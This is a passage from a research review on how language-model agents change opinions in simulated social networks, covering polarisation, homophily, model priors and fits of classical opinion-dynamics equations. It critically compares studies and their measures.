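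Opinions started as a bell curve, with 40 per cent of agents neutral. By the end, only 22.5 per cent were neutral on party allegiance, 5.1 per cent on abortion and 0.4 per cent on gun control. Most of the others had joined a left-leaning or right-leaning camp. The share of interactions within a camp rose by between 157 and 383 per cent, reaching between 48.5 and 88.3 per cent depending on the topic. Piao and colleagues report similar results with other models, including Llama-3.

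When the researchers replaced the self-chosen network with a fixed or random one, a single camp came to dominate. This is the clearest evidence here that agents' freedom to choose their ties can sustain polarisation. Similarly, agents in the reinforcement model leave the neutral point because of what they hear, but need homophily to stay in two camps.

The reason neutrality disappeared is less clear. Having to give reasons and persuade others may push an agent away from neutrality, whatever messages it receives. In one example, a supposedly neutral agent wrote that it strongly supported the Democratic Party. Right-leaning agents contradicted their assigned opinions more often than left-leaning ones, and the left-leaning camp was larger at the start.

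To correct this, Piao and colleagues made agents check whether their reasons, messages and opinions were consistent with their current position, and rewrite any that were not. The two camps then became about equal, and the researchers concluded that interaction, not the model's political bias, causes the polarisation. The self-check may have reduced that bias, but it also required agents to remain consistent, which could itself help to keep the camps apart, as could the reminders in Wang's prompts.

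### Homophily and group size

Cau and colleagues set the level of homophily themselves and did not let agents change their ties. Their 100 agents debated whether a ship is still the same ship after all its parts have been replaced (the Ship of Theseus), a question on which a model is unlikely to have a political preference. Each agent started at one end of the opinion scale or the other.

With equal groups and little homophily, agents running on Llama 3.2 3B soon moved towards agreeing that the ship was the same. More homophily slowed this drift, and at the highest setting several opinions coexisted at the end. Some ties between the groups must have remained even at that setting, because agents with identical opinions could not have changed each other.

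The drift towards agreement also occurred when only 10 agents initially agreed with the statement and 90 disagreed, as long as nearly all ties ran between the groups. In that network, members of the majority heard almost only from the minority, which gave the minority unusual influence. With moderate homophily, opinions stayed mostly on the negative side.

Gemma 3 4B agents hardly changed their opinions at any level of homophily. The two extreme camps at the end had been there from the start, which a researcher who looked only at the final state would miss. The agents began to change their opinions when the prompt also described their neighbours' opinions. If the groups were equal and had enough contact, most agents then moved towards agreement with the statement. Under complete homophily, the original split remained.

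Cau and colleagues ran each condition ten times but used the same network for all the runs at each level of homophily. Some differences between levels could therefore come from the particular networks rather than from homophily.

### Personality as an instruction

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks*, kept the platform's design fixed and varied the personalities in the prompts. Nearly all of the 991 runs had 100 agents, and most used Llama-3.1-8B. The agents discussed topics such as gun control and immigration, and could follow and unfollow each other. The feed favoured popular and recent posts, posts by followed accounts, and posts by agents with similar opinions. Every five rounds, the researcher privately asked the agents for their opinions on a scale from −3 to 3.

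Most of these societies converged on one side. In one run with highly agreeable agents, the split on gun control ended at 98 to 2. Highly neurotic agents were the exception, ending at 51 to 49 in the run shown. The variance of their opinions averaged 2.71, twice that of the baseline population. An even spread over the seven possible answers would have a variance of 4, so the two camps were not especially far apart.

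Highly agreeable agents reached consensus on a more extreme position than the baseline population did, and only 25 of their 598 replies went to the opposing side, compared with 72 of 435 in the baseline. Separately from the effect of the average personality, a wider mix of personalities made opinions more spread out but the camps less segregated. Bin Tareaf describes societies with little variety in personality as consensual echo chambers.

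The feed favoured similar opinions, which could have created the segregation, so Bin Tareaf repeated ten conditions without this preference. Of the 36 personality effects, measured against the baseline population, 33 kept the same direction, and Bin Tareaf concludes that the feed did not create the segregation. The test shows that the feed does not explain the differences between personalities. But the baseline also ran without the preference, so the comparison cannot show how much segregation the feed had added to every population.

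### A social network without people

*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million English posts made between April 2023 and May 2024 by 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, a social media platform similar to X. Each agent had a memory of its past activity, and most had a "backstory" that described their personality. The agents could post, search, reply, like, follow and unfollow as they chose, and were not taking part in an experiment on polarisation.

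The agents showed homophily. They were 1.91 times as likely to follow agents with similar posts, and members of the same network community were 1.22 times as similar as agents from different communities. Connected agents, including those without a backstory, also became more similar over the year. Hashemi and Macy regard this as consistent with social influence, but agents that run on similar models might also drift towards the same subjects and style without influencing each other. Over the same period, the posts became easier for software to recognise as machine-written, which fits either explanation.

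Political segregation was weak among the 1,988 agents with a clear political leaning, of whom 1,678 were liberal and 310 conservative. The assortativity coefficient was only 0.13, well below a human benchmark of 0.58. If both groups had similar numbers of ties per agent, about 77 per cent of ties would join agents on the same side, compared with 74 per cent by chance. A typical conservative agent would then have nearly three times as many ties to liberals as to conservatives. Most liberal agents would hear mainly from other liberals, but largely because liberals far outnumbered conservatives.

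Hashemi and Macy also report that agents were polarised about humans, and that their hashtags ranged from saving humanity to killing all humans. They scored each post as positive, neutral or negative and averaged the scores for each agent. The distribution of these averages had peaks near −1 and +1. As with the ratings of fact-checking notes on X, some of the extreme scores may belong to agents with very few posts about humans.

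### Which design choices go with which outcome?

| Study and condition | Whom agents hear | Relevant instruction | Can agents change ties? | Topic | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues, no added bias | Random partners | None | No | Claims with a known answer | Near-consensus |
| Same, strong confirmation bias | Random partners | Dismiss contrary information | No | Claims with a known answer | Starting differences mostly remain |
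| Sarangi and colleagues, similar exposure | Similar neighbours | Reminder of own opinion | No | One topic | More polarised, neighbours more alike |
| Same, opposing exposure | Opposing neighbours | Reminder of own opinion | No | One topic | Less polarised, neighbours more alike |
| Gu and colleagues, ChatGPT | Followed and recommended accounts | None | Yes, by similarity | Vaccines | Opposing clusters |
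| Same, Gemini | Followed and recommended accounts | None | Yes, by similarity | Vaccines | Towards consensus |
| Piao and colleagues, own ties | Contacts and strangers | Persuade others | Yes, freely | Party, guns, abortion | Two camps |
| Same, fixed or random network | Assigned contacts | Persuade others | No | Party, guns, abortion | One camp dominates |
| Cau and colleagues, Llama, low homophily | Mostly the other group | Persuade the other agent | No | Ship of Theseus | Drift towards agreement |
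| Same, complete homophily | Almost only own group | Persuade the other agent | No | Ship of Theseus | Fragmentation |
| Bin Tareaf, most personalities | Similar, popular and followed accounts | Personality | Yes, freely | Policy issues | Mostly one side |
| Same, high Neuroticism | Similar, popular and followed accounts | Personality | Yes, freely | Policy issues | Two moderate camps |
| Hashemi and Macy | Accounts they find or follow | Backstory | Yes, freely | Any | Weak political segregation |

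The studies differ in model, topic and scale, so comparisons between conditions within a study are the most informative. In these comparisons, contact with opposing views usually favours convergence, while exposure to similar views, strong homophily and free choice of ties favour lasting differences. Free choice of ties is not enough by itself, since Gemini agents and most of Bin Tareaf's societies had it and still converged.

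Instructions can have an equally strong effect. Telling agents to dismiss contrary evidence keeps their opinions apart, and reminding them of their past opinions or asking them to be consistent appears to do the same. A personality description can act as an indirect instruction about how to respond to disagreement.

The outcome also depends on the topic. In the runs with highly neurotic agents, opinions diverged on five of six contested topics but converged on immigration. Changing the language model can also change the outcome, even when the topic and rules stay the same, as it did with Gu's and Cau's agents. Most of these experiments used small or old models, so the results may not apply to current ones.

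Researchers built much of the pattern into several of these simulations. In Chuang's simulation, strong confirmation bias preserved the differences assigned to agents. Gu's rewiring rule connected similar users, and Cau's Gemma agents were polarised before the first debate. Piao's experiment is the best candidate for echo chambers that agents formed on their own, because most agents started near neutral and were not told to prefer their own side. However, they were instructed to persuade others, which could have pushed them away from neutral. Researchers could test this by having agents write the same reasons and messages without receiving any. If agents moved away from neutral just as fast, arguing for an opinion would explain the shift better than social influence.

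## What moves the opinions of language-model agents?

An agent may change its opinion because of what other agents write, or because it would have changed anyway. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by running each discussion twice. In the group version, 25 agents read their neighbours' arguments over ten rounds. In the solo version, the same agents began from the same first-round texts but read only their own previous reply. The agents ran on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration, or whether politics should move left or right.

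On their own, the agents lost an average of 44 per cent of their opinion variance, nearly all of it in the second round. In groups, they lost 70 to 86 per cent, depending on the network. More than half of the loss in a typical group would therefore have occurred without interaction.

In Fadel's experiment, interaction made agents more extreme. On a scale from −1 to 1, their average distance from neutral began at 0.70, fell to 0.60 when they were alone and rose to 0.78 in groups. In 53 of the 108 groups, all the agents that still had a leaning at the end were on the same side. In Piao's experiment, agents may have left neutral simply because they had to argue. Fadel's solo agents also had to write reasons, and they became milder. But most of them began with a clear view and were not told to persuade anyone, so their results don't settle whether having to argue was enough to move Piao's agents.

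### The model prior

Much of the solo drift probably comes from the model prior, the opinion a language model tends towards on a topic whatever view an agent starts with. To look for this prior, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, had pairs of agents debate twelve statements for five rounds. The statements included claims that vaccinations are necessary for public health and that Bach is a greater composer than Stravinsky. The agents' opinions usually moved towards one point per topic, mostly in the first round. That point was often close to the answer the model gave without an assigned opinion.

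The researchers then modelled each change of opinion as the sum of four pulls:

- **Interaction:** towards the partner's opinion.
- **Topic bias:** towards the model prior.
- **Agreement bias:** towards "agree", whatever the statement.
- **Anchoring bias:** towards the first speaker's opening position.

To tell topic bias from agreement bias, they also asked about the negated statement. An agent that follows a prior about the topic should reverse its answer, while one with an agreement bias tends to agree with both versions. Llama-3.1-8B had a strong agreement bias, Qwen2.5-7B had a negative one, and GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast had almost none. The drift in Cau's Ship of Theseus debates may have come from agreement bias rather than topic bias.

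In the small open models, topic bias was generally the strongest influence on opinions. In GPT-4o-mini and Grok, interaction had about as much influence as topic bias, or more. However, those two models also changed their opinions least, so interaction accounted for a larger share of a smaller total change.

Brockers and colleagues also changed a model's prior by fine-tuning Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, with a separate version for each level of opinion. Agents fine-tuned on strong disagreement were then drawn towards disagreement, while agents without fine-tuning were not, even when they started with the same opinion.

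### Agreement at the wrong value

In the DeGroot model, a connected group agrees on a weighted average of its initial opinions. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* tested this with 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents, which discussed topics such as Bitcoin, veganism and gene editing for 80 rounds. Their prompts instructed them to give their own previous opinion a weight of either 60 or 80 per cent.

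The agents' final opinions were close together, with an average standard deviation of 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they differed from the DeGroot prediction by 0.32 (root mean square error). When opinions were sorted into for, neutral and against, the prediction was right 32 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

Those figures mainly show that groups did not settle near the middle, where a weighted average of 20 randomly drawn opinions would usually fall. Another 150 runs give clearer evidence, because they began with a large majority on one side. Groups that started against Bitcoin mostly stayed against it, while groups that started in favour could switch. On veganism, opinions tended to move towards support instead.

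The DeGroot model was much better at predicting how fast agents converged. It implies that disagreement eventually shrinks each round by a factor of about |λ₂|, where λ₂ is the eigenvalue of the weight table W with the second-largest absolute value. The number of rounds needed to halve disagreement is then

ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

This gives about 3 rounds for |λ₂| = 0.8 and about 7 for 0.9. The measured times closely matched the formula. A network can therefore predict how quickly agents agree without predicting what they agree on. The match was partly due to the prompts, which told agents what weights to use. When the prompts left out the numbers, the final standard deviation was about twice as large.

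### An equation with a built-in opinion

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, added the missing pull to the classical equations. Their fullest model is

z_i(t+1) = λ_self z_i(t) + λ_neigh Σ_j h_ij z_j(t) + λ_0 z_i(0) + λ_b b

z_i(t) is agent i's opinion at step t, which ranges from −1 to 1, and the four weights λ add up to 1. The first term keeps the agent near its current opinion, and the second moves it towards its neighbours' opinions. The third term, taken from the Friedkin–Johnsen model, pulls the agent towards its initial opinion. The last pulls it towards b, an opinion that is the same for all agents and is estimated separately for each language model and topic.

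The share h_ij is neighbour j's portion of the total influence that neighbours have on agent i. It is proportional to exp(−γ|z_i − z_j|), and the shares add up to 1 over the agents that i hears. At γ = 0 all these neighbours have equal influence, and a larger γ gives more influence to those whose opinions are closer to i's.

The researchers ran 30 agents on random networks, using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 4B. For each model and topic, they estimated the weights from 24 runs and tested the predictions on eight other runs. They compared eight versions of the equation that included or left out each mechanism.

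Adding b to the Friedkin–Johnsen model reduced the accumulated error in the group's average opinion by between 14 per cent (Gemma on climate change) and 88 per cent (Llama on vaccines). Attachment to the initial opinion barely reduced the error, and homophily made no measurable difference once b was included. The table shows the fitted weights.

| Model and topic | Current opinion | Neighbours | Initial opinion | Pull towards b | Value of b |
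|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, climate | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Gemma, gun control | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Gemma, vaccines | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Llama, climate | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Llama, gun control | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Llama, vaccines | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Qwen, climate | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
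| Qwen, gun control | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Qwen, vaccines | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.49 |

The large weight on the current opinion affects only how fast opinions move. If averaging among neighbours leaves the group's mean unchanged, the mean settles at

(λ_0 × initial mean + λ_b × b) / (λ_0 + λ_b)

For Llama on gun control, a group that starts at −0.5 ends at about 0.69, and one that starts at +0.5 ends at about 0.81. The initial difference of 1 shrinks to about 0.12, even though this is one of the two cases in the table where the starting opinion matters most.

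A version without any influence from neighbours often predicted the test runs about as well, and sometimes better. Including b slightly increased the error in the predicted spread (variance) of opinions in all nine cases, so the equation explains how the group's centre moves much better than it explains whether the group divides.

Probine and colleagues accept that b may reflect effects of the prompt and the scoring as well as the model prior. A separate program scored each post by comparing it with one text for the statement and one against. Its scores agreed only moderately with human ratings, and were less reliable for sceptical posts than for posts that strongly agreed with the statement. Until an agent had posted, the researchers scored its prompt instead, so a difference in style between prompts and posts could look like a change of opinion.

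### How a small drift overrides the start

In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured drift directly in eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. An agent's opinion was its confidence that a claim was true, from 0 to 1. Each prompt presented one of seven confidence levels as the agent's own earlier answer, then gave another participant's estimate and asked for an update. The study made 73,080 measurements across the eight models, using seven possible estimates from the other participant, four ways of wording the message and 45 claims, plus controls without a message. Each measurement was based on the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers, which avoids the randomness of generated text.

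If each round shifts the average opinion by a constant amount d, then after T rounds the average is

m(T) = m(0) + Td, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose d is 0.02, which would be hard to notice in a single exchange. A group that starts at 0.7 reaches 1 after 15 rounds and one that starts at 0.3 reaches it after 35, so the starting opinion affects only how long it takes to get there.

A pull towards a prior also erases the effect of agents' starting opinions, but their opinions settle at the prior. If opinions move a tenth of the remaining distance to a prior of 0.8 each round, groups that start at 0.3 and 0.7 reach about 0.74 and 0.79 after 20 rounds, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.4 to 0.05.

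The smallest Qwen model comes closest to a constant upward drift in confidence. A typical exchange raised its confidence by 0.23 on true claims and 0.25 on common myths, so it seems to agree whether or not a claim is true. Dhayalkar then used the measured responses to simulate 10,000 agents. For four of the eight models, most populations ended up believing the myths they discussed.

A model's average drift does not always predict this outcome. Qwen2.5-7B drifted slightly downwards on average across the fifteen myths, yet 83 per cent of its simulated populations came to believe the myths they discussed. The simulations included only two of these myths, and drift can vary with the claim and with the agent's current confidence.

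### How much does a neighbour count?

In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, Yang (2026) measures a neighbour's influence on an agent separately from drift. Each prompt gives the agent's own opinion and one neighbour's, both on a scale from 0 to 100. Yang changes only the neighbour's opinion between prompts and fits a straight line to the agent's answers. The slope of that line is the coupling gain. A gain of 0.43 means that raising the neighbour's opinion by 10 points raises the agent's answer by 4.3 points.

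| Model | Coupling gain |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 |

Rewording the prompt hardly changed the gain. In a further check, reported for two models, an unattributed number moved agents about as much as a neighbour's opinion did, so the gain may reflect a general response to numbers in the prompt.

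The ranking of the models reversed when agents discussed in words with several others. Yang measured how far an agent moved towards a group whose written opinions differed from its own. The pull was 0.22 for Claude and 0.21 for GPT-5.5, but at most 0.01 for the other three models. In six-agent discussions, the Claude and GPT-5.5 agents ended about 3 to 5 points apart on average, while the others kept a spread of 59 to 76 points. These others included the DeepSeek agents, which were the most easily moved by one neighbour's number.

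Across sixteen models, group pull correlated at −0.70 with the final spread, so it accounts for about half of the variation in spread. The reversal is a reason to be cautious about results from pairs. Dhayalkar checked the measured responses against real groups of 12 agents and found that they predicted the next step better than DeGroot averaging did. But those agents also heard one neighbour at a time, so the check does not cover discussions where an agent hears several others at once.

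### Averaging or a prior?

Agents can reach agreement by averaging their opinions or by all moving to the model's prior. To distinguish the two, Yang starts groups at different average opinions and plots each group's final average against its initial one. The slope is 1 if the agents average their opinions, and 0 if the prior determines the outcome, because all groups then finish at the same place.

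The test also uses the average shift from start to finish, but an average shift of zero is not enough to show averaging. A model whose prior is 50 could pull every group to 50, and the shifts of groups starting at 20 and 80 would then cancel out.

Yang's theory uses the same equation as Probine and colleagues, but without homophily. In their notation, the slope of the final opinion against the starting opinion is λ_0/(λ_0 + λ_b). On the claim that the Earth is flat, the slope for Claude was −0.07, so the starting opinion made almost no difference to the final one. Claude's own answer was about 2 and the groups started at 48 on average, so the predicted fall was 46 points, and the measured fall was 46.2.

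Yang applied the test to Chuang and colleagues' finding that agents move towards accurate beliefs. Yang ran a new experiment with newer models rather than reanalysing Chuang's GPT-3.5 conversations. The table shows the average shift, in points.

| Claim | DeepSeek | Claude | GPT-5.5 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four debatable claims | −0.2 to +1.0 | −1.0 to +1.5 | +0.3 to +0.6 | −0.3 to 0 |
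| Vaccines are harmful | −6.5 | −28.3 | −26.6 | −0.4 |
| The Earth is flat | −18.4 | −46.2 | −46.1 | −0.2 |

On debatable claims, such as those about remote work and nuclear power, the slopes were close to 1, so the agents averaged. On the two false claims, the model's prior strongly influenced Claude and GPT-5.5 agents, while Gemini agents still averaged. Yang concludes that Chuang's explanation combines two processes, averaging on open questions and the influence of a model's prior on settled facts, and that the second depends on the model. Yang counts DeepSeek as averaging on vaccines, although its shift of −6.5 was clearly different from zero.

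For the two false claims, a prior near 0 is also at the end of the scale, so either could explain a move towards 0. Yang therefore repeated the test with facts whose answers lie away from both ends of the scale, such as the share of the Earth's surface covered by water (71 per cent). Qwen groups moved to about 71 whether they started at 15 or at 90, which the end of the scale cannot explain. GPT-5.5 and Claude groups did much the same, but DeepSeek and Gemini groups stayed close to their starting averages.

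The averaging in Yang's test on debatable claims seems to contradict the fitted weights for Llama, Qwen and Gemma, which imply slopes of at most 0.12 on climate, guns and vaccines. Model size may explain part of the difference, since Yang's models are far larger. But agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is not one of the small open models, were also insensitive to their starting opinions on debatable topics. The format of the exchange may matter more. Yang's agents exchange numbers, which they can average directly, while agents in the other two studies write posts or statements that another model scores. An agent writing an argument has to draw on what the model has learned about the topic, so the model's prior has more chance to influence the result. Using both formats with the same models and topics could test this.

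### Do agents move away from what they hear?

Dhayalkar reports repulsion, where agents move away from opinions they disagree with, in all eight small models, whereas Yang found none in five frontier models. Yang gave agents strong opinions and a hostile neighbour, and they either moved towards the neighbour or stayed where they were. Agents instructed to show confirmation bias also stayed apart but did not move further apart.

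The difference may lie partly in the measure. Dhayalkar divides an agent's change of opinion by its distance from the other participant:

weight = (new opinion − old opinion) / (other's opinion − old opinion)

A negative weight counts as repulsion. When the two opinions were at least 0.3 apart, between 5 and 24 per cent of updates had a negative weight, depending on the model. But if a model's opinions drift upwards without any message, an update can have a negative weight even when the message didn't repel the agent. Suppose an agent at 0.50 would move to 0.65 if asked to reconsider without a message. If it instead receives a message expressing an opinion of 0.20 and moves to 0.55, its weight is 0.05/(−0.30), or about −0.17, although the message made its answer 0.10 lower than it would otherwise have been.

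Yang's coupling gain avoids this problem because a drift that is the same for every message does not affect the slope. Model size could still matter, and some small models may really move away from the opinions they read, but the negative weights do not establish that they do.

Dhayalkar also found that 22 to 68 per cent of updates landed outside the range between the two opinions. Drift explains part of this too. When the count includes only updates that went against the direction in which the model drifts when it receives no message, the shares fall to between 4 and 38 per cent. The remaining updates rule out pure averaging and bounded confidence, which keep every opinion within the range of opinions heard. They could still come from reinforcement or argument exchange, under which an agent can become more extreme than anyone it has heard.

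### Does the network matter?

In Dhayalkar's simulations, network connectivity and the number of ties explained none of the variation in the final average opinion that the starting conditions left unexplained. In the real groups of 12, changing the network shifted the final confidence in a myth by at most 0.11, while changing the language model shifted it by up to 0.82.

This is expected if a prior dominates. Under DeGroot averaging, two groups with no ties between them usually settle at different values. With a strong shared pull towards b, the groups still end up close together.

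The simulations also limited how much the network could affect opinions. Each agent heard from one random neighbour per round, however many ties it had, and none of the networks had built-in communities of like-minded agents. The outcome measure was the average opinion, which can be the same whether a population agrees or is split into two opposed camps.

Networks matter more for speed, as the halving times in the Gemini 2.0 Flash experiments show, and for how far apart agents remain. Yang found that after four rounds the Claude and GPT-5.5 agents were about 35 points apart on a ring with two neighbours each, but no more than about 5 apart when everyone heard everyone. Fadel and colleagues found that variance fell least on a small-world network and most when all 25 agents read each other. Agents had six neighbours on average in the small-world network and 24 in the full network, so the comparison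 does not isolate the effect of the network's shape.

Echo chambers rarely formed in Fadel's networks. Only five of the 40 discussions that could be tested had clearly more ties between agents on the same side than chance would produce. The starting opinions were unrelated to the networks' communities, and agents could not change their ties. These results therefore do not contradict Piao's, in which agents chose their contacts and formed two camps.

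### Can bounded confidence describe a single step?

According to Probine and colleagues, earlier work had found that the Hegselmann–Krause model describes single steps of language-model agents well. In that work, *Sense and Sensitivity*, Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts to make agents imitate a reference model, then compared the agents' responses with it to test whether they carried out the intended rule. A good match shows that a language model can follow such a rule when prompted to, not that it does so by default.

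A rule that predicts single steps well can still get the final opinions wrong, because small errors can add up. If opinions drift by 0.02 a round, a rule that ignores the drift is off by 0.02 after one round and by 0.4 after 20. Dhayalkar found a similar gap with DeGroot averaging, which predicted single moves of Qwen2.5-3B agents reasonably well but wrongly predicted that the group would grow more confident in a myth that the agents came to reject.

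The fitted equation shows almost no homophily, but this is not strong evidence against a confidence bound either. The equation gave neighbours so little weight that the way it divided that weight among them hardly mattered, and changing γ over its whole range altered the error by at most about 1 per cent.

Any fitted rule also depends on the prompt. Ju and colleagues found that small changes in wording or spacing could alter how well agents followed the intended rule. Dhayalkar kept the network, starting opinions and contacts the same and changed only how confident the messages sounded. Populations of Qwen2.5-3B agents ended at an average of 0.30 when the messages sounded certain and 0.61 when they sounded unsure.

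## Do language-model agents match human data better than the classical equations?

The best case for language-model agents comes from *Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties* (Gu, Luo and colleagues, for the ICWSM 2026 conference on social media), which compared them with an equation-based model on the same real networks. The study built on the simulation in which ChatGPT agents split over vaccines and Gemini agents mostly agreed. Gemini had often written neutral or supportive tweets even when told to oppose vaccines, so the researchers gave each agent a real user's past posts instead of a numerical opinion.

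The data came from Twitter discussions of COVID-19 vaccines and the war in Ukraine, and Bluesky discussions of the 2024 US election, each with about 1,000 very active users. At each of 2,000 steps, a random agent reads a few posts and writes a new one. With probability p, it then drops one tie and adds a new contact, chosen in the basic version from five random strangers. The language model decides which tie to drop and which contact to add after reading the candidates' recent posts. The comparison models were Sasahara's model of influence and unfollowing, and a version in which everything changes at random.

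The table shows the average error against the real network. The last column gives the range across five models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini, Mistral, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2-72B.

| Dataset | Measure | Random | Equations | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | Modularity | 0.116 | 0.064 | 0.026–0.029 |
| Vaccines | Assortativity | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.029–0.033 |
| Ukraine | Modularity | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.019–0.023 |
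| Ukraine | Assortativity | 0.191 | 0.091 | 0.077–0.084 |
| Bluesky | Modularity | 0.056 | 0.026 | 0.016–0.024 |
| Bluesky | Assortativity | 0.101 | 0.002 | 0.006–0.013 |
| Bluesky | Average path length | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.036–0.044 |

On vaccines, the language models had less than half the equations' error on both measures. But on Bluesky, the equations matched assortativity better, and even random rewiring came closer than any language model to the real distance between users. Gu and colleagues' claim that language models "consistently outperform" the equations is therefore a little too strong.

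The margins also depend on the rewiring probability p. The researchers chose the value that best reproduced each real network, which was 0.03 for Bluesky, 0.2 for vaccines and 0.5 for Ukraine. Their comparison with the classical equations is fair only if they tuned the equations equally well. At p = 0.03, 2,000 steps replace only about 60 ties, so the best-matching Bluesky simulation hardly changed its starting network.

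Opinion changes were harder to reproduce. Most users never changed sides, so a model could score 80 to 90 per cent by predicting no change. Gu and colleagues therefore scored only users who did change. The language models gave the right new position (for, against or neutral) in 34 to 46 per cent of cases, compared with 34 to 41 per cent for the equations and 33 per cent for random updates. The equations did better in five of the 15 comparisons. Given that these users were known to have changed, a random choice between the two remaining positions would have scored 50 per cent.

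No language model was best in every case. Given identical prompts, any two models agreed on both whom to unfollow and whom to follow only about 30 per cent of the time. They agreed more often on whom to unfollow than on whom to follow. A researcher who chooses a model is therefore also choosing a rewiring rule that they cannot write down.

### Do people choose contacts the same way?

Those results do not show whether the agents choose ties for the same reasons as people. Papachristou and Yuan (2025), in *Network formation and dynamics among multi-LLMs*, compared individual choices by giving people and five language models the same questions. They asked 100 people to imagine choosing a friend at college and 103 to imagine choosing a professional contact at work. Each person picked one of three candidates, described by their similarity to the participant, their number of ties and the number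 of contacts they had in common with the participant.

In both settings, the three factors had the same order of importance for people and models. Both tended to choose similar candidates as friends and dissimilar ones at work. Three factors have only six possible orders, so a matching order is not a very demanding test. The fitted choice probabilities are better evidence. The probabilities for people and models usually differed by less than 0.10, and never by more than 0.32, in total variation distance, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for completely different ones.

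However, repeated answers from the same model were much more alike than answers from different people. A population built from one model may therefore match the average person but lose much of the variety between people. The participants also chose from short profiles in a survey, which is very different from deciding whom to unfollow after an argument.

### Supporters of Italian parties

*Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (Composta, Fontana and colleagues, ICWSM 2026) modelled the 2022 Italian general election. Its 100 agents ran for 21 simulated days on two versions of Llama without safety filters. Twitter data supplied the agents' political leanings, activity and typical toxicity. The agents supported the Right, the Centre-Left, the Third Pole or the Five Star Movement, and discussed immigration, civil rights, nuclear energy and a benefit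 for people in poverty.

The agents resembled real supporters most in how often they replied to their own side. With a feed that favoured popular posts from followed accounts, the median correlation with the real figures reached 0.85. But each correlation uses only four values, one per political group, so it would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant, and about 91 per cent were not significant. For replies between groups, the medians were only 0.17 to 0.4. The agents also failed to reproduce which groups were most toxic, and their posts were less varied in tone than real ones.

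The researchers ran a classical equation, the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in parallel on the agents' network. Both tended to move opinions towards neutral, the language-model agents in jumps and the equation gradually. On civil rights, for example, the Third Pole agents jumped to full approval in the run shown, while the other three groups did not move. The equation moved those three groups slowly towards neutral.

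Composta and colleagues suggest that language models have difficulty with finely graded scores. But the prompt offers only five labels, from "strongly opposed" to "strongly supportive", and the graphs show each group's median, so even a gradual shift would appear as a step once half the group had changed label. Jumps may also be realistic. In Chacoma and Zanette's experiment, most people kept their answer and the others moved a long way. The Italian study had no record of how real supporters' opinions changed, so it can't show whether the agents or the equation came closer.

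### Following individual users over time

In *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics*, Berjawi, Khatoun and colleagues (2026) used an approximate record of real users' opinions over time. They copied two Twitter networks, of about 700 users discussing COVID-19 and 500 discussing the 2020 US election. They measured a user's opinion each day as the average sentiment of that day's posts, from −1 to 1. They used the first 70 per cent of the period to set each agent's attributes, including rhetorical style, emotions, position in the network and stubbornness. The language model, Mistral-7B, then had to predict opinions over the remaining 30 per cent without seeing new posts.

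The table shows the average error in individual opinions. The Hegselmann–Krause model was the most accurate of four classical models.

| Method | COVID-19 | Election |
|---|---|---|
| Hegselmann–Krause, ε = 0.2 | 0.309 | 0.312 |
| Mistral, full version | 0.150 | 0.121 |
| Mistral, without neighbours' opinions and posts | 0.255 | 0.195 |
| Mistral, without memory | 0.265 | 0.216 |
| Mistral, without personal attributes | 0.380 | 0.299 |

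Agents that received no input from others also beat the best classical model, so part of the advantage does not come from social influence. Without personal attributes, the language model did worse than the best classical model on COVID-19 and only slightly better on the election. The classical models lacked most of this personal information and used the same parameters for everybody, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of language from the benefit of having more information about each user.

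The classical results also appear inconsistent. When ε is 0, neither the Hegselmann–Krause nor the Deffuant–Weisbuch rule can change any opinion, so both should have the same error. But for the election, Berjawi and colleagues report 0.371 for one and 0.450 for the other. Either the two models started from different opinions or at least one figure is wrong, so the size of Mistral's lead is uncertain until someone reruns the models.

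The researchers acknowledge that sentiment is an imperfect measure of opinion. For example, an angry post defending vaccination would count as negative. The study therefore shows that a language model may predict the tone of people's posts better than these equations do, which is useful but not quite the same as predicting their views.

### People among polarised agents

*Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network* studied people, using agents as the other users of a social network. Each of the 122 participants spent ten minutes as the only human on a platform with 30 GPT-4o-mini agents that had already discussed universal basic income. In one version the agents held extreme views and argued confrontationally, and in the other they were moderate. Posts in favour of universal basic income made up 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the feed.

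| Rating of the discussion, from 1 to 5 | Polarised | Moderate |
|---|---|---|
| Polarised | 4.46 | 3.35 |
| Emotional | 3.58 | 2.44 |
| Driven by group identity | 3.00 | 2.59 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 2.07 | 2.90 |

These differences are large, but the prompts had told agents with stronger opinions to sound more certain and emotional, so the ratings mainly confirm that participants noticed this. They do not show that the agents would have become polarised without instructions, because the researchers fixed the agents' opinions and the agents wrote nothing new while participants were present.

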